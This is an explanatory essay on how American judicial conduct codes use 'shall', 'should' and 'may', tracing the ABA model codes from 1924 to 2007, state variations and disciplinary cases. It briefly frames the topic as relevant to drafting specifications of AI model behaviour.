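# "Shall", "Should" and "May" in Judicial Conduct Codes and in Rules for AI Behaviour

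## Judicial conduct codes and the verbs they use

A judicial conduct code is a set of ethics rules for judges. It covers how they behave on the bench, when they have to step aside from a case, and much of what they do off duty, such as the clubs they join and the charities they raise money for. In the United States, nearly every code is based on a template from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of lawyers, which issued versions in 1924, 1972, 1990 and 2007.

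Much of the difference between those versions lies in the verbs. In 1990 the ABA replaced most uses of "should" with "shall" and defined "shall", "should" and "may" in the preamble, so that a judge could tell from the verb whether a rule binds or only advises. Did the defined verbs make clear to judges what they must do, what the drafters merely recommend and what remains their own choice? The answer also matters to companies that build AI models, which now publish specifications of how those models are to behave and have to separate what a model must always do from what it should normally do and what it may do. Defined verbs might help there too if they made duties clearer for judges, and if they didn't, it is worth knowing why before anyone copies them.

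### Who writes a code and who adopts it

The ABA has no power over judges, so its Model Code is a draft that a state can adopt, alter or reject. When the ABA finished the 2007 revision, the state chief justices recommended it to one another as a foundation, but the Conference of Chief Justices' *In Support of Adopting the Format and Numbering System* left the decision to each state. The state's highest court usually makes that decision.

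Gray (2003), in *The American Bar Association Model Code of Judicial Conduct*, counted 49 states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts' Judicial Conference with codes that followed the ABA's 1972 or 1990 text. Montana was the exception, with rules dating from 1924. A state commission then drafted new ones. According to the court's order in *Matter of Montana Code of Judicial*, the commission waited for the ABA to finish its revision, held eight open meetings, and kept as close to the national text as Montana's courts and judicial elections allowed. It took comments from judges and lawyers until June 2008, then reviewed the draft again. Montana is now among the 37 jurisdictions with a revised code in the American Bar Association's *Jurisdictional Adoption of Revised Model Code of Judicial Conduct*. That count is low because it omits the *Vermont Code of Judicial Conduct* (2021).

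Whether a canon binds judges depends partly on who adopts it. The State Bar of California adopted the ABA's canons in 1928, but a year later a court held that the bar had no jurisdiction over judges, because the state constitution prohibited judges from practising law. The adoption therefore had no effect, though the wording of the canons had not changed. *Canons of Judicial Ethics* (Henderson, 1969) records the episode in a state-by-state survey.

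The American Bar Association (ABA) had no written standard for judges in 1921, when its members censured Kenesaw Mountain Landis, a federal judge who was also drawing a salary as the commissioner of baseball. A committee under Chief Justice William Howard Taft then drafted one, which the ABA adopted in 1924 as the Canons of Judicial Ethics. Nearly every canon in a later reprint, *Canons of Judicial Ethics* (1952), uses "should". The ABA offered the canons as a "guide and reminder" for judges and did not intend them as grounds for discipline, though many states later treated them as binding rules. It designed the 1972 Code of Judicial Conduct for enforcement, but the drafters kept "should" under a preface (reprinted in the encyclopedia article *Code of Judicial Conduct*) that made the standards mandatory unless the text indicated otherwise. The 1990 Model Code introduced "shall" and the definitions.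 The 2007 revision kept "shall" and rearranged the material into numbered rules.

### Which parts bind

The American Bar Association's *Model Code of Judicial Conduct* (2003), which is the 1990 text with some later amendments, has five canons, each a broad norm stated in one sentence. Canon 3, for instance, says that a judge "shall perform the duties of judicial office impartially and diligently". Each canon is divided into sections, which set out specific rules. Section 3B(9), for example, forbids a judge to make public comments that could reasonably be expected to affect the outcome of a pending case. Many sections are followed by commentary that gives reasons and examples. The code also has a preamble on its purpose and how to read it, a list of defined terms, and a part on which rules apply to retired and part-time judges.

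The canons, sections, defined terms and part on application are authoritative, and lawyers call them the black-letter text. The commentary is for guidance, and the drafters wrote in the preamble that they did not intend it as a source of additional rules.

The preamble is the only place where the drafters explained "shall", "should" and "may", but it does not list itself among the code's authoritative parts. The code's list of defined terms omits all three verbs. The commentary also uses "must" often, and the preamble does not define that word. For example, "A judge must not independently investigate facts in a case" reads like a flat prohibition, but it appears in the commentary to Section 3B(7). The section itself, which deals with private communications about a case, contains no such words. A judge who wants to know whether the sentence is a rule has to look at where it appears as well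 as at its verb.

The 2007 format changed which parts of a code can be the basis for discipline. The Vermont version has four canons with numbered rules under each, and nonbinding comments that explain the rules or set aspirational goals. The Wyoming Commission on Judicial Conduct and Ethics' *Wyoming Code of Judicial Conduct* restricts discipline to violations of a rule and uses the canons to help interpret the rules. Under the 1990 format, a judge could violate a canon directly. Gray lists several such cases, including that of a New York judge who twice signed a dead mother's name to a credit card application, which no specific section mentions. The 2007 change probably lost little in practice, because its drafters moved the broad duties, including the duty to avoid impropriety and its appearance, into the numbered rules.

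### From complaint to discipline

Every state has a judicial conduct commission that hears complaints about judges. Most were created between 1965 and 1980, according to the National Center for State Courts' release *Judicial conduct commission data now available using interactive tool* (2025), and they mostly consist of judges, lawyers and members of the public.

California's Commission on Judicial Performance meets about every seven weeks to consider new complaints. It orders an investigation if the alleged facts would amount to misconduct, assuming they are true and have no innocent explanation. Staff may interview witnesses, read court records or observe the courtroom. Unless the complaint turns out to have no merit, the judge gets a chance to respond. The commission can then close the case, issue a private or public sanction, or begin formal proceedings, which make the charges and any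 hearing public. The commission's *Overview of Commission Proceedings* lists the sanctions, from least to most severe, as an advisory letter, private admonishment, public admonishment, public censure and removal from office. The judge can ask the state supreme court to review the result.

States divide the work of judicial discipline differently. According to the *Judicial Misconduct Procedures Report* (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2024), one body in Alabama investigates and files charges, and a separate Court of the Judiciary tries them. The ABA's model disciplinary rules have the commission find facts and recommend a sanction, but reserve public discipline for the state's highest court. Federal judges answer to councils of judges in their own circuits. A council can reprimand a judge, but only Congress can remove one, through impeachment.

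In most states, Gray explains, the power to discipline judges ultimately comes from the constitution, a statute or a court rule, which authorises discipline for things like "willful misconduct". Commissions use the conduct code to give that phrase some content. A wrong ruling is not ordinarily misconduct, and the remedy for legal error, if there is one, is an appeal. This largely explains the figures in the Commission on Judicial Performance's *Active & Former Judges*. Of the 1,786 cases that the California commission concluded in 2025, it closed 1,683 without any inquiry, many of them complaints about a decision the complainant disliked. It closed another 69 after looking into them. The other 34 ended in sanctions, 13 of which were public.

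### Four kinds of rule

Linguists and philosophers call verbs like "shall" and "may" deontic, from a Greek word for what is binding. The 1990 Model Code has clear examples of each basic use.

An obligation is a duty to do something, as in "A judge shall dispose of all judicial matters promptly, efficiently and fairly" (Section 3B(8)). A prohibition is a duty not to do something, as in "A judge shall not testify voluntarily as a character witness" (Section 2B). Forbidding an act is the same as obliging someone to refrain from it, and permission can also be defined in terms of obligation. If O(*A*) means "*A* is obligatory", then *A* is forbidden when O(not-*A*) holds and permitted when it doesn't. Section 3B(11) contains both a prohibition and a permission. A judge shall not praise or criticise jurors for their verdict outside a court order or opinion, but "may express appreciation" to them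 for their service.

A recommendation doesn't fit into this scheme. Under a single sentence of Section 3C(1), a judge "shall diligently discharge" administrative duties and "should cooperate with other judges and court officials" in running the court. On the 1990 definitions, a judge who declines to cooperate breaks no binding rule here, so in the logic of O alone, declining is permitted. But the drafters plainly preferred that judges cooperate. "Should" expresses that preference without imposing a duty, which is why it has given drafters more trouble than the other verbs.

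### What a verb can and can't settle

When a rule uses "shall", a judge, or a commission considering a complaint, still has to work out whether there is a duty at all, what it requires, and what follows from a breach. It is easy to confuse these questions and so expect too much of the word.

The verb is good but not conclusive evidence that a duty exists, because the standing of the document also matters. The 1924 canons show this most clearly. By the 1960s Henderson could find courts giving much the same "should" sentences quite different standing. Minnesota's supreme court had adopted them as the proper standard of conduct for all judges of courts of record, while Kentucky's highest court recognised them as persuasive authority in disciplinary proceedings. Delaware's supreme court had adopted them only as advisory for the state's other judges.

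The verb in a rule affects how strongly the rule binds, but not how exactly it describes the conduct. The ban on voluntary character testimony binds judges as strongly as Section 3B(4), under which a judge shall be "patient, dignified and courteous" to the people in the courtroom. A judge asked to appear as a character witness knows from the ban what to do, but Section 3B(4) is much less help in judging a sarcastic remark. Gray (2009), in *Ethical Standards for Judges*, collects remarks for which judges were sanctioned, including one from a 2008 Maryland case that begins "Would you like some cheese with that whine". Perhaps that judge should have expected a sanction, but the word "shall" does not mark the point at which dry humour becomes discourtesy.

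The consequences of a breach are looser still. Under the 1990 definition, violating a "shall" can lead to discipline, but the drafters wrote in the preamble that they did not expect every violation to do so. They wanted commissions to consider how serious the conduct was, whether it formed a pattern, and how it affected other people or the courts. The model disciplinary rules in the American Bar Association's *Section II. General Provisions* take the same approach. They make any violation of the code a ground for discipline and offer sanctions from removal down to a confidential agreement to take a course or get treatment, but according to the commentary, some misconduct is too minor for any sanction. A judge who snaps at a lawyer once may well have breached Section 3B(4), yet a commission could properly close the file, even though the section uses the same "shall" that requires her to step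 aside from a case in which she has a financial stake.

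## The 1990 Model Code's change from "should" to "shall"

The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Rules Governing the Conduct of Judges* (1974), a state version of the ABA's 1972 code with a few local changes, uses "should" almost throughout. It says that a judge "should not practice law" and should "facilitate the performance of the administrative responsibilities of other judges". Both rules were mandatory under the ABA's preface, but the verb did not show this, and a judge who skipped the preface could easily take them as advice. The 1990 Model Code sorted such sentences into duties and recommendations.

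### The three definitions

The American Bar Association's preamble defines the terms in three sentences. The drafters intended "shall" and "shall not" to impose "binding obligations the violation of which can result in disciplinary action". "Should" and "should not" are "hortatory", meaning they urge without commanding. They state "what is or is not appropriate conduct", but a commission cannot discipline a judge for breaching them. "May" either "denotes permissible discretion" or, depending on the context, refers to "action that is not covered by specific proscriptions".

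Lawyers who summarised the scheme agreed on "shall" and "should" but differed on "may". Gray lists "may" twice, once with the binding verbs and once with the hortatory ones. An opinion in the Montana case *Harris v. Smartt* describes it only as the verb for discretionary conduct, which leaves out the drafters' second meaning.

The code's Terminology section does not define "shall", "should" or "may", and this has a small practical effect. The drafters put an asterisk beside a defined term where it appears in a rule, so a judge who reads that she must step aside if she "knows*" of a certain interest can see that the word has a special meaning. "Should" has no asterisk, although it also has a special meaning.

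The definitions also cover only "the text", which in the preamble seems to mean the black-letter rules. Outside those rules, the drafters used the words less carefully. In the commentary to Section 3B(7) they wrote that all parties "shall be included in communications with a judge" as far as reasonably possible, though they did not intend the commentary to add rules. In the preamble they wrote that the degree of discipline "should depend" on factors such as the seriousness of the breach. If their definition of "should" applied there, commissions would be free to ignore seriousness, which the drafters can't have intended.

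The ABA amended the code in 1997, 1999 and 2003, and the 2003 edition includes all three sets of changes. Most concern campaign speech and campaign money. The appendix listing the changes has no entry for the preamble, so its definitions of the verbs appear unchanged since 1990. One amendment inserted a new Section 3B(10), on promises about future cases, so each later section in 3B is numbered one higher than in 1990.

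### What the Terminology section does to a "shall"

The 1972 code had no glossary and defined a few terms in the canons that used them. The 1990 drafters collected their definitions in one place, and the 2003 edition has 21 entries, each followed by a list of the sections where the term matters. Some entries settle minor details, such as which relatives fall within the "third degree of relationship", while others determine how much a "shall" requires.

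"Require" is the clearest case. Under Section 3B(4), a judge shall be courteous to the people she deals with in court and "shall require" similar conduct of lawyers, staff and others under her control. Under the glossary entry, she has only to "exercise reasonable direction and control" over people who are subject to it, so she does not breach the rule merely because a clerk is rude, as a literal reading would imply. If a clerk insults a litigant, a judge who had trained the clerk properly and then dealt with the complaint has complied, but one who heard the insult and laughed has not.

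The code uses the same construction elsewhere with weaker words in place of "require". A judge "shall urge" relatives in her household not to accept certain gifts. A candidate for judicial office "shall prohibit" employees who serve at the candidate's pleasure from doing campaign work that the candidate is barred from doing, but need only "discourage" other employees from doing it. All of these provisions are binding, and the second verb sets how hard the judge or candidate has to try. Of these verbs, the drafters defined only "require".

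"Knowingly" and "knows" limit a duty to what the judge actually knows. Under Section 3E(1)(c), a judge shall step aside if she knows that she or a close relative has an economic interest in a party to the case. The Code defines knowledge as "actual knowledge of the fact in question", so it is not enough that she ought to have known. A commission may, however, infer actual knowledge from circumstances.

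Taken alone, the knowledge requirement would reward a judge who never opened her brokerage statements. Under Section 3E(2), she shall keep informed about her own economic interests and make a reasonable effort to keep informed about those of her spouse and of minor children living with her, which closes most of the gap. But the duty to step aside covers more relatives than the duty to keep informed, including parents and adult children wherever they live. If a judge's grown son owns a large block of shares in a party and hasn't mentioned it, she has no duty to ask him, and no duty to step aside on that ground until she learns of it.

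"De minimis", a legal term for something too small to matter, has the most striking effect of the three. Under the 1972 code, owning any interest in a party, "however small", was grounds for disqualification. The 1990 drafters excluded a de minimis interest, defined as one so insignificant that it "could not raise reasonable question as to a judge's impartiality". Suppose a judge owns one share in a large bank being sued in her court. Under the 1972 wording she should step aside. Under the 1990 wording the share almost certainly doesn't disqualify her, and Section 3B(1) then requires her to stay, since a judge "shall hear and decide matters assigned" to her unless the rules require disqualification.

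The new rule is somewhat less certain than the old one, which anyone could apply because a single share was too many. A judge with a few thousand dollars of the bank's stock now has to decide whether reasonable people would question her impartiality, a question she already had to ask under the general clause of Section 3E(1).

### Old and new wording compared

The drafters did more than replace "should" with "shall". Most of the rules below also differ in other wording between the two codes. The 1972 wording comes from Minnesota's version.

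| Subject | 1972 | 1990 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testifying to someone's character | "should not testify voluntarily" | "shall not testify voluntarily" | None |
| Deciding cases promptly | "should dispose promptly of the business of the court" | "shall dispose of all judicial matters promptly, efficiently and fairly" | Wider |
| Comment on pending cases | "should abstain from public comment" | shall not make public comment that might reasonably be expected to affect the outcome or impair fairness | Narrower for public comment, with a new limit on private comment |
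| Financial interest in a party | should step aside for an interest "however small" | shall step aside for an interest that is more than de minimis | Narrower in amount, wider in the relatives covered |
| Practising law | "should not practice law" | "shall not practice law", but may represent herself and advise family without pay | Narrower |

The rule on prompt decisions became firmer and broader. The drafters replaced "the business of the court" with "all judicial matters" and added efficiency and fairness to promptness. They explained in the commentary that a judge has to devote adequate time to the work and be punctual, while respecting the parties' right to be heard. Neither version sets a deadline. Under the 1990 "shall", a judge who delays a ruling for eight months knows that she can be disciplined, but she has no more guidance than the 1972 rule gave on whether eight months is too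 long.

The drafters narrowed the rule on public comment, however. Read literally, the 1972 version applied even to a judge who discussed another state's pending appeal while teaching an evening class. Lisa Milord was the reporter for the 1990 revision (the person who assists a drafting committee and records its reasoning). In her 1992 history, *The Development of the ABA Judicial Code*, quoted by Gray, she noted that judges often mentioned such cases in teaching and writing "without diminishing the fairness of those cases". No one had ever disciplined a judge for it, according to Gray, but the ABA was concerned that the language was "overbroad and unenforceable". The drafters therefore kept the ban only for comment that might reasonably be expected to do harm. They also added a ban on nonpublic comment that might substantially interfere with a fair trial.

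Gray thinks the narrower rule is also vaguer, and several states evidently agreed. The commentary to Maine's code defends an absolute ban because of the "difficulty of assessing the impact of public comment on an unknown audience". California, Delaware, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Missouri, New York and the federal courts also refused the ABA's qualification but adopted other parts of the 1990 text. Delaware and the federal courts dealt with the teaching problem by exempting scholarly presentations made for legal education, and California lets judges use legal education programmes to discuss appellate cases in which they took no part. Massachusetts limits its ban to Massachusetts proceedings.

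These solutions seem better than the ABA's, because a judge knows whether she is in a classroom and whether a case comes from her own state, but has much less idea what effect a remark will have once a newspaper prints it.

The comment rule was one of several that the 1990 drafters narrowed when they changed "should" to "shall", though the pattern is imperfect. A drafter can leave a broad "should" alone because nobody expects a commission to enforce it to the letter, but a binding rule needs exceptions for harmless conduct. On a literal reading of the 1972 ban on practising law, a judge who looked over her mother's lease was in breach. The 1990 drafters made the ban binding and exempted unpaid help for relatives. Under the 1972 code, judges should not serve as an officer or manager of any business, while the 1990 code makes an exception for a family firm. A judicial candidate, who in 1972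 should not "misrepresent" certain facts, now shall not "knowingly" misrepresent them. The drafters may have narrowed some of these rules for reasons unrelated to the verb.

Discriminatory clubs are a partial exception. The ABA had discouraged judges from belonging to them since 1984. Gray records that it made the provision mandatory in 1990, and a judge now "shall not hold membership" in an organisation that practises invidious discrimination. The rule itself has no exceptions, but the commentary lets a judge who was in office when the code took effect spend up to a year trying to change the club's practices before resigning, provided she stops taking part in its other activities.

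### Why the drafters changed the verbs

The revision began with a survey, from which the ABA's Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility concluded in 1986 that the 1972 code was generally working well but needed a comprehensive review. The committee and a subcommittee carried out the review from 1987 to 1990. Three of the subcommittee's eight members were judges, and four more judges attended as liaisons from other bodies. In *Trustees of the Justice System* (1994), Bagula and Coates, one a lawyer and the other a San Diego judge, contrast the subcommittee's membership with that of the 1972 committee, on which they count eight judges and five others.

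Writers at the time mostly described the new verbs as a clarification. Shaman, Lubet and Alfini (1990), in *1990 Code of Judicial Conduct*, reported that the revised terminology was meant to make clear that the code was mandatory. Shaman was also a liaison to the subcommittee, so he was in a good position to know. Bagula and Coates wrote that "shall" was meant to remove any question that a rule was optional, or that a breach would be "reviewed less severely". On this account, judges already had the duties and the drafters only stated them more clearly.

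Abramson (1996), in *Canon 2 of the Code of Judicial Conduct*, agreed that the drafters wanted clarity but described the change differently, calling the 1972 language of Canon 2 "aspirational and hortatory" and the 1990 language mandatory. If the 1972 "should" was only an aspiration, every state that adopted the new verbs exposed its judges to discipline for ignoring what had been advice. If it was already binding, the new verbs only removed the excuse that it was optional.

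The wording of the 1972 code favours the first account. Minnesota's version says part-time judges are "not required to comply" with certain sections, including the ban on practising law. This exemption would be pointless if full-time judges were also free to ignore those sections. Another provision tells a candidate to stop subordinates from doing "what he is prohibited from doing under this Canon", and the canon's prohibitions all use "should not". The 1972 drafters plainly thought that "should not" could prohibit. Abramson's reading is still understandable, because even the sentence that applied the code to judges was "All judges should comply with this Code" until the 1990 drafters changed its "should" to "shall".

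Bagula and Coates report that many California judges objected to using "shall" throughout the code, but don't give the judges' reasons. The judges may have read "should" as Abramson did. Or they may have accepted that the rules were binding but still preferred "should" because it would give them something to argue if a commission investigated them.

The drafters also knew that commissions often disciplined judges under the canons, the broad opening sentences, apart from the specific rules beneath them. The committee gave this as its reason for not replacing the canons with plain headings such as "Impropriety", which no one can violate. Strictly speaking, this explains why the canons remained full sentences, not why their verb changed. But once commissions were punishing judges under sentences that began "A judge should", there was an obvious case for a verb that gave fair warning.

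The warning was not very specific. Abramson found that courts often fell back on the title of Canon 2, the duty to avoid impropriety and its appearance, when a judge's conduct might not violate any other provision. The commentary in the 1989 draft gave examples of apparent impropriety, such as uttering racial epithets and asking a litigant in a pending case for a personal favour in another matter. The ABA dropped those examples and kept a general test of whether the conduct would lead reasonable minds to think the judge less able to do the job with integrity, impartiality and competence.

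Milord's history, at least in the passages that Gray and Bagula and Coates quote, explains the revision rule by rule and gives no general explanation for the change of verb. She comes closest when discussing the rule on reporting other people's misconduct, where she blames the "weakness of the language" in the 1972 version, along with a perceived decline in professional behaviour. M. Peter Moser, who chaired the standing committee, described a similar aim in the rules on life outside court, writing that limits that had "implicitly governed" such activities were now explicit.

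Six of the seven canons in the 1972 code used "should". The exception was Canon 4, which said that a judge "may engage in activities to improve the law", and its drafters meant this as encouragement. In 1990 the ABA folded Canon 4 into a canon on outside activities in general, and all five canons of the new code use "shall". Section 4B still allows judges to lecture and write about the law, but the encouragement to do so is now in the commentary. Bagula and Coates feared that judges, who are trained to notice where a provision appears in a text, would conclude that reforming the law had become no more welcome than any other outside activity. They did not object to "shall" itself and kept it in their own proposed redraft.

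Their complaint is fair. The drafters had just defined "should" as the verb for urging judges to do something without compelling them, so they could have written in the rule that judges "should" work to improve the law.

### The duties that stayed "should"

The drafters used "should" for a judge's duties in only four places in the black-letter text:

- Section 1A: a judge "should participate in establishing, maintaining and enforcing high standards of conduct".
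- Section 3C(1): a judge "should cooperate with other judges and court officials" in running the court.
- Section 3D(1): a judge who learns that another judge has probably violated the code "should take appropriate action".
- Section 3D(2): the same applies when a lawyer has probably violated the rules for lawyers.

The drafters of the 1990 code kept some uses of "should" deliberately. In the 1972 version of Section 1A, a judge should help to establish and enforce high standards and "should himself observe" them. They split this sentence, keeping "should" for the duty to help establish and enforce the standards but writing that a judge "shall personally observe" them. They split the sentence on administration, now Section 3C(1), in the same way. At the end of Section 1A, they changed the rule that the code's provisions "should be construed" to further its purpose to "are to be construed".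 Under the new definitions, the old wording might have looked like a suggestion about how to read the code.

The preamble doesn't explain why the drafters kept these four. All four involve other people. A judge can observe high standards on her own, but she can't establish them for the profession alone, and how well she cooperates depends partly on whom she has to cooperate with. That can't be the whole explanation, because the drafters used "shall" for other duties that concern other people. A judge who supervises other judges "shall take reasonable measures" to see that they deal with their cases promptly, and a judicial candidate "shall encourage" relatives to meet the same standards of political conduct. But in both cases it is clear whom the duty concerns and roughly what the judge or candidate has to do, whereas it would be hard to show that a judge had failed to participate in establishing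 high standards.

The two provisions in Section 3D need a different explanation, since a judge could easily hear of a colleague's misconduct and do nothing. The drafters made reporting mandatory for serious violations that the judge actually knows about. In other cases, Gray reads the 1990 text as giving judges discretion over how to respond. But the drafters had defined "may" as the verb for discretion and didn't use it here, presumably because they wanted judges to lean towards acting.

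When Florida considered its own version of the 1990 code, commenters on the draft asked for "shall" instead of "should" in several places, particularly Section 3D(2). The Florida Supreme Court agreed in *Code of Judicial Conduct, In re*, so a Florida judge who learns of a lawyer's probable misconduct has a binding duty to act, whereas the ABA's version only recommends action.

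## "Should" as advice, presumption or duty

"Should" expressed a binding duty for Florida's judges for more than twenty years, until the state's version of the 1990 Model Code took effect on 1 January 1995 and made the word advisory. North Carolina kept "should" as a binding term, and in 2010 its supreme court removed a judge who had argued that a "should not" was optional. Georgia's drafters call "should" advisory, yet a Georgia judge can face discipline for ignoring it. A judge therefore has to know which code she is under, and sometimes how the courts read it, to tell how firmly "should" binds her.

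### "Should" in ordinary English

Linguists class "should" and "ought" as weaker than "must" and "have to". In *How to Say Ought in Foreign* (2008), Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou illustrate the difference with the remark that everybody ought to wash their hands after using the bathroom, but employees have to. The remark makes sense only if "ought" demands less than "have to". Similarly, "you should call her, but you don't have to" is consistent, while "you must call her, but you don't have to" is a contradiction.

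Their explanation, somewhat simplified, uses possible situations. Let *R* be the set of all the ways events could go if everybody obeyed the rules in force. A person must do something if she does it in every member of *R*. A further standard, such as courtesy or efficiency, picks out the best members of *R*, and she should do whatever she does in all of those. Since these are also members of *R*, whatever a person must do she also should do, but the reverse doesn't hold. A customer who leaves without washing his hands breaks no rule, though he falls short of a standard most people accept.

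The 1990 definitions fit this account well, but the 1972 drafters used the weaker "should" for what they regarded as rules. People often do this in speech. When a presiding judge tells a new clerk "you should be at your desk by nine", the clerk knows it is an order because of who is speaking. Readers of a written code don't have that cue, so the 1972 drafters had to establish the code's authority in a preface.

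### A duty in polite form

Under the ABA's 1972 preface, which the encyclopedia article *Code of Judicial Conduct* quotes, the canons and text "establish mandatory standards unless otherwise indicated". The Supreme Court of Florida kept this rule when it adopted the code in *In re the Florida Bar-Code of Judicial Conduct* (1973). Its version states the standards that judges "should observe, and these are mandatory unless otherwise indicated", so "should" appears in the same sentence that makes the standards binding.

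The Florida justices plainly meant "should" in Canon 5 to impose duties. The canon limited judges' outside business interests, and nearly all its limits used "should". The court gave sitting judges two years to come into "strict compliance", because making them rearrange their finances at once would cause great hardship. Judges would not have needed that time if the limits had been only advice.

The drafting did not make this policy clear. Florida's Canon 6 told a judge that he "should" regularly file public reports of outside pay and, in the next sentence, that he "shall" file an annual financial report with the state's disciplinary commission. Both duties were mandatory under the preface, but a judge who noticed the two verbs might reasonably have wondered whether the first report mattered less. The preface allowed for exceptions where "otherwise indicated" but didn't explain what would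 count as an indication.

William Belk lost his judgeship over the same reading of "should". Belk won election to a North Carolina district court in November 2008. He was also a director of Sonic Automotive, a chain of car dealerships that paid him about $143,500 that year. Canon 5C(2) of the state's code provided that a judge "should not serve as an officer, director or manager of any business". At a training course a month before he took office, the director of the state's Judicial Standards Commission told him that he would have to leave the board. Belk disagreed, first in person and then by letter. The chair replied that the commission had no power to waive the rule, and the state supreme court refused Belk's request to amend it, but he stayed on the board.

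When the commission charged Belk, he argued that the canon was only a "suggestion or guide". The Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected this in *In re Inquiry Concerning a Judge* (2010). It reasoned that Canon 5C(2) was expressly "subject to the requirements of" Canon 5C(1), which used "should", so the drafters must have regarded a "should" as a requirement. The court added that if "should not" were permissive, judges would also be free to practise law, solicit money for political parties and join organisations that discriminate unlawfully, because the code used "should not" for all of these.

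The argument from the cross-reference is weak, because a drafter can write "subject to the requirements of" without considering the verb in the other subsection. The argument from consequences is better, since it is hard to believe that North Carolina meant to let its judges run a law practice while in office. But it depends on "should" being either mandatory or permissive. The ABA's 1990 definitions offered a third possibility, in which a judge who joins a board acts inappropriately but a commission can't discipline him for it.

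Belk had heard the commission's interpretation from its director and chair before he took the oath, so "should" had not misled him. "Shall not" would have given him no new information, though it would have deprived him of an argument. The court also found that he had lied to the commission's staff by claiming that Sonic provided his health insurance. It removed him for both the lies and the board seat, and the removal disqualified him from holding judicial office again and from receiving retirement benefits.

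A binding "should" doesn't make every breach punishable. Another charge arose because Belk shouted at the chief judge of his district in her office and called her a "political hack" after she refused him a day off for a Sonic board meeting. The commission found a violation of Canon 3A(3), under which a judge "should be patient, dignified and courteous" to people he deals with officially. The court had just held that "should" was mandatory, but it disagreed with the commission because a single outburst at a coworker doesn't normally merit discipline.

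In New Jersey, Judge Ernest Alvino had escaped discipline for similar reasons. Canon 3A(5) of the state's code read "A judge should dispose promptly of the business of the court". The committee that hears complaints found that he had taken unreasonably long over two cases. In *Matter of Alvino* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted that he may literally have violated the canon but held that this wasn't misconduct. The court reasoned that he was a hard-working judge who had handled thousands of cases, and that an inadvertent delay that was unusual for him called for administrative correction.

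In *Alvino*, the justices treated promptness as a duty, writing that the code "requires" it and never suggesting that "should" made it optional. They were just as lenient about a duty that didn't depend on the canon's wording. For eighteen years Alvino had left blank the part of his weekly report meant to list cases awaiting his decision, and nobody had objected. The court thought it unfair to punish him suddenly for this, but added that a wilful refusal would have earned at least a public reprimand. He would probably have fared the same under the 1990 "shall", since the ABA's drafters didn't expect every transgression to end in discipline.

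### Advice, with and without a penalty

If the 1990 definitions had applied to the same "should not", a judge in Belk's position would not have been removed for violating that canon.

A drafter who adopts the definitions therefore has to check every "should" left over from the old code, and Florida's text shows what can happen otherwise. Florida's supreme court adopted the new code, including the ABA's definitions almost word for word, in *In re Code of Judicial Conduct* (Overton, 1994). But where the ABA's Section 2C says that a judge "shall not" belong to an organisation that practises invidious discrimination, Florida's version says "should not".

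By Florida's own definition, the ban on discriminatory clubs is advice. The commentary implies that it is binding, since a judge who fails to change her club's practices within a year "is required to resign immediately". But the commentary can't create that duty, because it isn't a source of rules. A commission could still try to rely on Section 2A, under which a judge "shall" act in a way that promotes public confidence in her impartiality. The court paid enough attention to Section 2C to add a list of acceptable organisations to the commentary, from the Knights of Columbus to the Girl Scouts, but it didn't discuss the verb "should". North Carolina's justices later gave almost this result as an example of what nobody could have intended.

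Section 3E(2), on keeping informed about one's own finances, uses "shall" in the ABA's text and "should" in Florida's. A Florida judge who never opens her brokerage statements therefore ignores advice but does not break a rule in that section.

*Ga. Code. Jud. Cond. Canon Preamble* (2016) defines "should" as "an advisory statement of what is or is not appropriate conduct", but violating a "should" provision "may be grounds for disciplinary action". Violations of a "shall" provision "are grounds" for such action. Georgia amended the paragraph containing these definitions in September 2016, less than nine months after the code took effect.

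The two halves of Georgia's definition are hard to reconcile. A judge who can lose her reputation or her office for not following advice will sensibly treat it as a rule, so the word "advisory" is misleading. Perhaps the drafters wanted to keep minor lapses out of the disciplinary system while still allowing discipline for a judge who flouts the same advice year after year. That would be a reasonable policy, but the definition contains no test for telling the two apart. And because even violating a "shall" leads to discipline only some of the time, the difference between "are grounds" and "may be grounds" is small.

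A breach of a "should" might instead count only as evidence. A commission would still have to prove some other violation, but it could cite the ignored advice to show that the judge knew better. The paragraph doesn't rule out this reading, but a judge can't rely on it.

### Discretion

When the ABA revised the Model Code in 2007, it classed "should" with "may" as a permissive term. Where a rule contains "a permissive term, such as 'may' or 'should,'" the matter is left to "the personal and professional discretion of the judge", and no discipline should follow for anything the judge does within the bounds of that discretion. The code published by the Wyoming Commission on Judicial Conduct and Ethics has the same sentence in its Scope section.

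For a judge worried about discipline, the 2007 position is close to the 1990 one. The difference is larger for a judge who wants to know how to behave. In 1990 "should" indicated which choice was appropriate, whereas the 2007 sentence treats "A judge should accept" and "A judge may accept" as the same kind of statement. Few English speakers would treat them that way. On the linguists' account, a friend who says "you should see a doctor" is ranking the options, while one who says "you may see a doctor" is not.

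The phrase "within the bounds of such discretion" also leaves open discipline for conduct outside those bounds. Suppose a rule stated that judges should cooperate with court administrators. A judge who declined because she thought a new filing system wasteful would be using her discretion. One who declined because an administrator had refused to hire her nephew would probably be outside its bounds, though the Scope section doesn't define them.

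In practice the clause rarely applies, because the 2007 drafters hardly used "should" in the rules. The 1990 code still used "should" for four duties, and the drafters changed three of them to "shall": cooperating with other judges and court officials, responding to likely misconduct by judges, and responding to likely misconduct by lawyers. The fourth, promoting high standards in the profession, became a comment. In Wyoming's code it reads "Judges should participate in activities that promote ethical conduct among judges and lawyers". The clause about permissive terms applies to rules, so it doesn't cover this "should". The Scope section treats such comments as aspirational goals.

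Under the preamble to Maine's code, as quoted in *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. Introductory Note*, the black-letter rules are binding and enforceable "when using terms such as 'shall' or 'must'". A judge there can infer that a rule using "should" doesn't bind her.

### Reporting a colleague

The most important "should" in the 1990 code concerns a judge who learns that another judge has broken the rules. Under Florida's version of the 1972 code, a judge "should take or initiate appropriate disciplinary measures" for any unprofessional conduct he became aware of, by a judge or a lawyer. The preface made this mandatory, but the 1990 drafters divided the duty in two. Under Section 3D(1) of the American Bar Association's text, a judge who "receives information indicating a substantial likelihood" that another judge has violated the code "should take appropriate action". If she knows of a violation that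 "raises a substantial question as to the other judge's fitness for office", she "shall inform the appropriate authority". Section 3D(2) has the same structure for misconduct by lawyers.

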